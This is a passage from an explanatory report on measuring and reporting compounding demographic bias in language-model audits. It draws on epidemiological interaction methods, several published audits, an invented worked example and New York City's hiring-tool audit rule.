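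The single-attribute criterion, tested against shuffled labels, flagged 52 pairs on the trait scores, only about nine of which Addis also flagged. An auditor relying on this criterion would therefore have reported more than twice as many "intersectional" groups as Addis did and missed most of the groups that depart from addition.

On the trait scores, gender identity and sexual orientation interacted more strongly than any other pair of attributes in every model. Their 12 combinations make up less than 2% of the pairs tested but received a third of the flags. Some of those flags arose only because one unusual combination shifts the residuals of neighbouring ones. Once the researchers accounted for "transgender person and queer", "man and queer" stayed significant in only 4 of the 12 models where Addis had flagged it. When they accounted for "man and queer" instead, "transgender person and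 queer" stayed significant in all 13.

This finding doesn't depend on Addis. Regression on separate answers and MAIHDA, the multilevel method from health research, each flagged the three main combinations of gender identity and orientation in at least 12 of the 13 models. The weaker flags are less reliable. A repeat audit of five of the models with 5,000 new personas reproduced only about half of all the flagged pairs.

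The counterfactual quartets, which change two labels and keep everything else in the description the same, give the interaction contrast directly. The table shows the median contrast across the 13 models, in standard deviations of each trait. The brackets give the number of models with a significantly positive contrast, then the number with a significantly negative one:

| Trait | Transgender and queer | Dalit and poor | Woman and queer | Older and upper middle class |
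|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | +0.47 (13, 0) | −0.12 (0, 8) | +0.09 (8, 0) | +0.02 (1, 0) |
| Conscientiousness | +0.29 (10, 1) | +0.29 (9, 0) | +0.05 (2, 1) | +0.01 (0, 2) |
| Anxiety | −0.32 (1, 10) | 0.00 (1, 6) | −0.04 (1, 1) | −0.01 (0, 2) |
| Depression | −0.12 (0, 7) | +0.06 (3, 6) | −0.02 (0, 1) | 0.00 (0, 2) |

The last column shows the comparison in which the researchers expected almost no effect. The transgender and queer contrast was about five times as large overall, and larger in every model. When the researchers changed "man" to "woman" instead of "transgender person", the contrast clearly exceeded the comparison in only five models. The interaction therefore seems to concern transgender people specifically, rather than everyone who differs from a heterosexual man in both gender and sexuality.

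Ten of the 13 models attributed significantly less anxiety to queer transgender people than the sum of the two labels' separate effects would predict, which is the opposite of compounding. The effect is small in practical terms, since a typical model's rating in the main audit was 0.28 points below the additive prediction on a questionnaire that runs from 0 to 21. Methods that treat the answers as ordered categories found an effect in the same direction, so the finding doesn't depend on treating a four-point scale as continuous.

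The interaction between caste and class exceeded the comparison in 12 of the 13 models. Dalits are at the bottom of the traditional caste hierarchy, and Brahmins are at the top. Changing both "Brahmin" to "Dalit" and "rich" to "poor working class" produced higher conscientiousness and lower extraversion than adding their separate effects would predict. An employer might welcome extra conscientiousness, so even this robust interaction between two disadvantages isn't clearly a compounded harm. For depression, the interaction was significantly positive in three models and significantly negative in six, so whether the combination makes a person seem more depressed or less depends on the model.

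### When the direction changes

Rahul and colleagues also rewrote every prompt for 3,000 personas, changing the scenes, questions, answer labels and system prompt but not the identity labels. The main identity combinations still interacted in most models, but only a few models still showed lower-than-predicted anxiety for queer transgender people. An auditor who used only one wording could have correctly identified which identities interact but been wrong about whether combining them makes outcomes better or worse.

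The direction can also change with the outcome. In Yan and colleagues' study of film recommendations, Llama 3 8B recommended a larger share of films associated with race when cues suggested that a user was Black rather than white, and the increase was larger for women than for men. For films associated with gender, Black users got a smaller share than Asian users among those with female cues, but the two groups barely differed among those with male cues. The gap between Black and Asian users differed by 14 percentage points between female and male cues.

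Being Black and a woman therefore had a larger combined effect on stereotyped recommendations of films about race and a smaller one on those of films about gender. A researcher who measured only the first kind would report compounding, while one who measured only the second could report that one identity masks the other.

Even the effects of single cues varied by model. Of the nine identities tested, seven significantly changed the recommendations in Llama 3 8B, but only four did in Qwen3 8B. Some results were consistent, though. Hints that the user was Black or a child had a significant effect in all five models, and hints that the user was white had one in none. Because of this variation, an interaction found in one model is weak evidence that another model has it.

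Boufaied and colleagues compared models' accuracy on questions whose correct answer fits a stereotype with their accuracy on questions whose correct answer contradicts one. When the people in the questions differed by race and socioeconomic status, the models were more accurate if the answer fitted the stereotype. But when the people differed by race and gender, five of the six models were more accurate if the answer contradicted it. Earlier studies with the same benchmark also gave mixed results. These patterns concern how models use stereotypes, not whether a combined group fares worse than the sum of the separate attributes' effects would predict.

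### Comparisons that cannot settle the question

Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked models to explain decisions about people in hiring, medicine, credit and law. Each of 80 scenarios had two versions that differed only in the person's demographic attributes, usually signalled by a name. Five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered both versions, which gave 400 pairs of explanations. Veldanda measured the explanations on eight metrics, which covered features such as length, tone, hedging and reading level.

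All eight showed highly significant disparities, but the test was almost certain to produce that result. Veldanda measured the absolute difference within each pair, dropped the pairs with no difference, and tested whether the typical remaining difference was above zero. Every remaining difference was positive by construction, so the tiny p-values show only that many explanations changed when the name changed. They don't show that the changes were larger than those from switching between two names from the same group, or that they consistently favoured one group.

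Only seven of the 80 scenarios vary more than one attribute, which gives 35 pairs across the five models. Comparing these with the other 365 pairs could reliably detect only a difference of at least about half a standard deviation, and the threshold is probably higher because the 35 pairs share seven scenarios. Adding the separate effects of each attribute would be enough to explain a larger disparity in the combined pairs, and the test may be too small to detect one. Even thousands of such pairs couldn't show whether the combined disparity exceeds the sum of the separate ones, because a pair such as a white man and a Black woman covers only two of the four combinations of race and gender.

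Audits of hiring and medical advice often use weak tests too. According to Rahul and colleagues, an audit of disability bias in hiring scenarios and another of medical question answering both use versions of the single-attribute criterion, as Gupta and colleagues do. The hiring audit tests whether adding a second attribute shifts the answers further than the first attribute did alone. When Rahul and colleagues applied that rule to data with no interactions, it produced a false positive in every dataset. A version that compares each group with the most privileged one did the same.

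Some researchers fit interaction terms, one outcome at a time. Rahul and colleagues give two examples, an audit of race and gender bias in GPT's hiring judgements and an older study of the occupations that language models associate with different groups. Fitting interaction terms is the right kind of test for compounding if the researchers correct for the number of outcomes and report the scale.

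### The audits under one definition

The audits' findings are more consistent than their titles suggest if compounding means that the combined effect of several attributes differs from the sum of their separate effects. Single attributes often change a model's behavior, and these effects can add up to a large gap between people with several disadvantages and the reference group. Combined effects that differ from the sum are less common. They are specific to particular combinations of attributes and can reduce a disparity as well as enlarge it.

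The two largest searches found interactions at similar rates. Rahul and colleagues found them in 3.0% of pairs, and Yan and colleagues in 12 of 405 contrasts (about 3%). Both figures count only interactions large enough to detect, so they shouldn't be read as estimates of how often identities interact. A larger audit of the same models would probably flag more.

None of these audits found anything like the large excess in Claude 3 Opus's errors on science questions in the MIT study, but they mostly measured other things. A model's reading-level adjustments for two disadvantages could add up almost perfectly, and the model could still refuse far too many questions from users with both. To learn whether Claude's pattern was rare, evaluators would have to measure errors and refusals in all four groups for many more models, using many descriptions of each kind of user.

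## How should results for combined groups be reported?

Readers can check whether disparities compound in Claude 3 Opus's refusals because Poole-Dayan and colleagues printed the rates for all four groups. They can't check this for its accuracy by education and English proficiency, because those figures appear only in a bar chart. Epidemiological studies also often leave out the figures needed for this check. *Recommendations for presenting analyses of effect modification and interaction* (Knol and VanderWeele, 2012) cites a survey in which only 11% of studies reported the separate effects of both factors as well as their joint effect.

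### Four steps and two templates

Knol and VanderWeele propose four steps for a study with two yes-or-no factors:

1. Compare every cell with a single reference group, using risk differences, risk ratios or odds ratios with confidence intervals.
2. Give the effect of one factor at each level of the other.
3. Give a measure of interaction on the additive scale and another on the multiplicative scale, both with confidence intervals.
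4. List the variables that the analysis adjusted for.

They offer separate templates for effect modification and interaction, which differ in the second and fourth steps. In their example, a trial of supportive housing for homeless adults, housing might reduce hospital stays more for people with jobs. A researcher deciding whom to house is studying effect modification, and has to report only the effect of housing at each level of employment and adjust only for confounders of housing. A researcher who wants to know whether giving people jobs would make housing work better is studying interaction. That researcher also has to report the effect of employment with and without housing, and list adjustments for confounders of both factors.

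Researchers still do not clearly distinguish the two. *The use of race and ethnicity in air pollution epidemiology* reviews 107 studies of whether the effects of pollution differ by race or ethnicity. Of these studies, 23 described their approach only in terms such as "interaction" or "stratification".

One of Knol and VanderWeele's worked examples asks whether antidepressants raise the risk of diabetes more in people with a chronic disease. The rates in brackets are simple division of the published counts:

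| | No antidepressant | Antidepressant | Risk ratio for antidepressants |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No chronic disease** | 1.0 (243 of 24,438, or 0.99%) | 1.16 (153 of 15,623, or 0.98%) | 1.16 |
| **Chronic disease** | 1.55 (338 of 11,598, or 2.91%) | 2.07 (246 of 8,857, or 2.78%) | 1.34 |

The relative excess risk due to interaction (RERI) is 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.003 to 0.73. The multiplicative measure is 1.15, with an interval from 0.89 to 1.49. Both point towards a larger effect in people with a chronic disease, though neither is conclusive.

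But the raw rates suggest the opposite. People on antidepressants got diabetes slightly less often in both rows, and the interaction contrast is about −0.1 percentage points. The risk ratios differ because the researchers adjusted for age, sex and the use of certain sedatives, though differences in follow-up time may also matter. A reader who saw only the ratios could not tell how much the result depends on the adjustment. Knol and VanderWeele treat the counts as optional, but this example is a good reason to require them.

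They suggest that the reference group could be the cell with the lowest risk, but in an audit this would sometimes reverse the meaning of the result. In the matched biographies of the MIT study, Llama 3 made the fewest errors on science questions for the more educated Iranian user. Using that user as the reference changes the excess from +17.8 points to −17.8, because being American then counts as the second "disadvantage". An evaluator who wants to know whether disadvantages compound should choose the group with neither disadvantage as the reference, before seeing any results.

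### What STROBE asks for

STROBE is a 22-item checklist for reporting observational studies in medicine. Vandenbroucke, von Elm and colleagues explain each item in *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* (2007). For interactions, they recommend a table with the separate effect of each factor and the joint effect, all measured from the same baseline. Readers can then calculate the interaction on either the additive or the multiplicative scale. In their example, the odds ratios for blood clots are 3.7 and 6.9 for two risk factors separately and 34.7 for both together. Adding the separate effects predicts 9.6 and multiplying them predicts about 25.7, so the joint effect exceeds both predictions. Knol and VanderWeele's template also requires the effects within each level and the interaction measures with their confidence intervals.

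In the STROBE guidance, Vandenbroucke and colleagues also ask authors to state which subgroup comparisons they planned and which they thought of after looking at the data. *Effect Modification Analyses in Individual Participant Data Meta-Analyses* examines studies that pool patients' records from several sources. Of 149 reports with at least one analysis of effect modification, 84 claimed to have planned one in advance, and only three stated which direction they expected. The direction matters for a claim of compounding because a combined effect smaller than the sum of the separate effects is also an interaction.

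### A template for testing a model

Epidemiologists don't have to worry about a new version of the human body coming out in the middle of a study. An evaluator of language models needs to record a few extra things:

- the exact model version, the dates of testing, the system prompt and the sampling settings
- the number of questions, the number of wordings of each profile, and the number of answers to each prompt
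- counts of wrong answers and refusals in every cell, in separate columns
- the main outcome and scale, with the reason for choosing them and whether the choice came before the results
- every combination tested, including those that showed nothing

*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) proposes a similar standard with nine fields. One field lists the gaps for combined groups beside the gap for each individual attribute, because an improvement on one attribute can hide a decline for a combined group. This adds little work, since the evaluator only applies existing metrics to more groups.

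Here is a complete table for an invented test. The evaluator put 1,000 science questions to a model under all four profiles, in 10 wordings each, and took one answer every time. Each cell therefore has 10,000 answers. Gaps are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| | Wrong answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| More educated native speaker (reference) | 1,000 (10.0%) | 100 (1.0%) |
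| More educated non-native speaker | 1,400 (14.0%) | 200 (2.0%) |
| Less educated native speaker | 1,600 (16.0%) | 150 (1.5%) |
| Less educated non-native speaker | 2,500 (25.0%) | 260 (2.6%) |
| Gap by English, more educated users | +4.0 (2.8 to 5.2) | +1.0 (0.6 to 1.4) |
| Gap by English, less educated users | +9.0 (7.5 to 10.5) | +1.1 (0.7 to 1.5) |
| Gap by education, native speakers | +6.0 (4.7 to 7.3) | +0.5 (0.1 to 0.9) |
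| Gap by education, non-native speakers | +11.0 (9.5 to 12.5) | +0.6 (0.1 to 1.1) |
| Joint disparity | +15.0 (13.6 to 16.4) | +1.6 (1.2 to 2.0) |
| Rate in the last cell if the gaps added | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| **Excess disparity** | **+5.0 (3.0 to 7.0)** | **+0.1 (−0.5 to +0.7)** |
| Risk-ratio measure of interaction | 1.12 (0.98 to 1.27) | 0.87 (0.61 to 1.23) |

The note under it would read:

> We tested Model X, version 2.1, on 2–6 March 2026 with no system prompt and default sampling. Before testing, we chose wrong answers, measured in percentage points, as the main outcome because we want to know how many errors a fix would prevent. We tested no other combinations. Every question appeared under every profile, so we did not adjust for difficulty. The intervals allow for variation between questions and between wordings.

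And this sentence reports the main result:

> The model got 25.0% of questions wrong for profiles of less educated non-native speakers, 5.0 percentage points more (95% CI 3.0 to 7.0) than the 20.0% predicted by adding the separate gaps for education and English.

The sentence refers to profiles because the evaluator didn't test real people. It also includes the scale, which is essential here because the interval for the ratio measure includes 1. The refusal column supports only the weak statement that the test found no clear excess. The test can't rule out an excess of 0.7 points, which would be over a quarter of the refusal rate in the last cell.

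This table follows the interaction template because the evaluator set both attributes. If an evaluator instead rewrote real users' questions in fluent English, only English proficiency would change, so the table would keep the gaps by English proficiency at each level of education and drop the gaps by education.

### Misleading forms and their repairs

Reports mislead most often when they print only the worst-off group's result. "Errors reached 25% for less educated non-native speakers" is true of the completed table, but it would also be true if one disadvantage alone produced the whole gap. Printing the other three rates takes one more line and lets readers check whether it did.

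Comparing p-values between groups is a subtler mistake. Suppose less education raises the error rate by 5 points among non-native speakers and by 3 points among native speakers, each with a standard error of 2. Only the first gap is significant. But the difference between the gaps is 2 points with a standard error of about 2.8, so there is little evidence that the effect of education depends on whether the user is a native speaker. Vandenbroucke and colleagues call this a recurrent problem, citing a review in which 43 of 73 observational studies analysed subgroups. Most of the 43 claimed differences between groups, but only eight formally tested for an interaction.

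Overlapping confidence intervals can lead readers to the opposite mistake, concluding that two gaps don't differ when they do. For example, independent estimates of 4.0 points (2.0 to 6.0) and 7.2 points (5.2 to 9.2) have overlapping intervals, yet the difference of 3.2 points is statistically significant. Reporting the interaction contrast with its own interval avoids both mistakes.

Readers need the reference group's rate as well as the ratio, because a ratio alone can make a trivial harm look larger than a serious one. Vandenbroucke and colleagues report that among male British doctors, smokers died of lung cancer at 14.6 times the rate of non-smokers, but of coronary heart disease at only 1.6 times the rate. Yet smoking was associated with more extra deaths from heart disease (382 per 100,000 a year, against 232 from lung cancer), because non-smokers died of heart disease much more often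 than of lung cancer. Likewise, "three times as many refusals" could mean a rise from 0.01% to 0.03% or from 10% to 30%.

An excess reported as a percentage also needs a stated denominator. *Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies* (Kowall, Stang and Rathmann, 2025) describes the attributable proportion, which divides the interaction contrast by the rate in the doubly exposed group. In the completed table it is 5/25, or 20%. The same excess is a third of the joint disparity, so a report could correctly say that either a fifth or a third is due to the combination, depending on the denominator.

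Bar charts need a mark for the additive prediction. If the bars are at 10%, 14%, 16% and 25%, the last is the tallest, but it would also be the tallest at 20%, the additive prediction. A short line across the last bar at 20% shows how far the result exceeds that prediction. *Meta-analytical methods to identify who benefits most from treatments* recommends plotting the estimated interaction beside the effects in each group, with circles in place of squares so that readers don't mistake one for the other. An evaluator could do the same with a small second panel that shows the excess and its interval.

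Some reporting mistakes are only in the wording. For example, "the disadvantages compounded to a 15-point gap" implies that the whole gap is due to compounding, when only 5 points of it exceed the sum of the separate gaps. "A 15-point gap, 5 points more than the sum of the separate gaps" is more accurate.

Finally, evaluators who find no significant interaction should report the joint disparity and the confidence interval in the same sentence, so that readers don't take the result to mean "fair". If the last cell had been 20%, the excess would have been zero, but less educated non-native speakers would still have had twice the reference group's error rate. The interval is needed because a non-significant result may only mean that the test was too small. Vandenbroucke and colleagues advise against calculating a study's power after the results are in, since the confidence interval already shows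 how precise the estimate was.

### What MIT announced and what the study tested

MIT News announced the study of less educated and non-native users in February 2026. The article is clear that the users were short biographies, and its figures are accurate. But it supports Kabbara's claim that the effects compound mainly by reporting that users with both disadvantages saw the largest declines, which could also happen if the two effects merely added together.

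The article could have supported the claim of compounding for at least one model, Claude 3 Opus. It reports that the model refused nearly 11% of questions for less educated non-native speakers and 3.6% with no biography. Those two figures can't show compounding, because they would be the same if the model had refused 7.1% of questions for each group with one disadvantage, in which case the excess would be zero. In fact, the model refused between 3.0% and 3.8% for each of the other three groups, rates the article left out, and the excess was 7.4 points.

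There are two smaller differences. The paper's refusal table divides users into Americans and foreigners, while the article describes the foreign group as non-native speakers. The article also calls the chatbots "state-of-the-art", although all three models were at least a year and a half old by then. A version that avoids these problems is about as short as the original:

In tests from 2024, Claude 3 Opus refused 10.9% of questions when a biography described the user as a less educated foreigner, and 3.0% to 3.8% for the other three kinds of user. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused fewer than 2% of questions for every group.

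### New York City's rule on hiring tools

New York City already requires some companies to publish results for combined groups. Local Law 144, passed in 2021, bars employers from using an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the auditor divides the share of each group that the tool selects by the share for the most selected group to get the "impact ratio". The auditor does this separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

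The notice includes an invented audit of a tool that screens résumés. These are six of its 14 combined groups. The last column is simple arithmetic, with white men as the reference group and rejection as the bad outcome:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio | Excess rejections, in points (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 | |
| White women | 385 | 197 | 51.2% | 0.981 | |
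| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 | |
| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.876 | −4.7 (−16.9 to +7.4) |
| Asian men | 321 | 167 | 52.0% | 0.997 | |
| Asian women | 295 | 135 | 45.8% | 0.877 | +5.2 (−5.3 to +15.8) |

Black women and Asian women have almost the same impact ratio, but the tool rejected Black women less often, and Asian women more often, than adding the separate race and gender gaps would predict. An impact ratio for a combined group therefore can't show by itself whether disparities compound. Neither difference from the prediction is close to statistically significant, even though the example has 2,571 applicants.

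Readers can do this calculation only because employers must publish the number of applicants and the selection rate for every group. This is better than the practice in many audits of language models. The counts also let readers catch mistakes, and the notice itself seems to contain one. Its table for race and ethnicity has 408 Hispanic applicants and 204 selections, for an impact ratio of 0.97. In the combined table, Hispanic men and women add up to 395 applicants and 172 selections, for a ratio of 0.84. The 13 missing applicants can't account for 32 missing selections, and the counts for every other group match.

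The rule handles small groups less well. An auditor may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify this and still publish the group's size and rate. In the résumé example, the tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, which gave them the lowest ratio, 0.789. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. It seems reasonable that the rule lets the auditor leave this group out.

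But precision depends on the number of people in a group, and the 2% cutoff is based only on their share of the total. With 100,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, even though the standard error of its selection rate would be only about 1 percentage point. With few applicants, the auditor may have to keep groups that are far too small for a precise estimate. In the notice's second example, a tool scores 168 people for "culture fit", and two of the combined groups have four people each. Both groups exceed 2% of the total, so the auditor has to include their ratios.

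Tiny groups can also distort other groups' ratios, because the highest selection rate is the denominator. In the second example, one group of four shares the top rate of 75%. If every applicant had a 50% chance of a high score, at least one of the two groups of four would reach 75% about half the time. Any group with a rate of 50% would then have a ratio of 0.67 or lower by chance alone. The rule doesn't require confidence intervals, which would make this problem obvious. It lets employers use test data if they have too little historical data for a "statistically significant bias audit", but it doesn't define that phrase.

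For tools that give scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this misses differences elsewhere in the distribution. For example, half of every group might score above the median while hardly any Asian women reach the top tenth. The published ratios would all be 1, but an employer who interviews only the top tenth would reject nearly all Asian women.

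Equal ratios also don't show that a tool treats equally qualified people alike. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) says the impact ratio is appealing because it can be calculated without knowing who would have been good at the job, but calls it "limited and misleading" as the only measure of fairness. Real applicants from different groups may also apply for different jobs. The ratios are useful for describing who gets through, but they can't identify the cause. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process, or how auditors should interpret the evidence.

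New York City's AEDT law doesn't require employers to take any specific action based on an audit's results, even a bad ratio, although the city refers discrimination claims to its human rights commission (Cooley, *NYC Releases FAQ on City's AEDT Law*, 2023). The state comptroller called enforcement of the law "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). That may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement by the enforcing agency in general and to inventory their automated hiring tools.

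### Would anyone read the full table?

Readers can miss the main result in a table with 12 rows. Most people will read only the abstract or the headline, and a journalist with an hour to write a story won't calculate an interaction contrast. A researcher might fairly argue that saying "the effects compound" at least gets the problem noticed.

The answer is to write a short summary as well, and to put it first. It needs the rate for users with both disadvantages, the rate for the reference group, the rate that addition predicts, and the scale. For the completed table, 40 words or so are enough:

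> For every 100 questions, the model gave 25 wrong answers to less educated non-native speakers and 10 to more educated native speakers. If the separate gaps for education and English simply added together, the first group would have received 20 wrong answers, so the disparities compound in percentage points.

A null result can be reported in the same way. If the last cell had been 20%, readers of the summary would still learn that the model gave these users twice as many wrong answers, and that the separate gaps account for all of the difference.

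The summary of an audit with hundreds of combinations can't list every rate, but it can give the number of combinations tested and how many had a disparity larger or smaller than the sum of the disparities for each attribute alone. The rates for all the combinations can go in a data file, so that readers who prefer another scale can redo the comparison on it.
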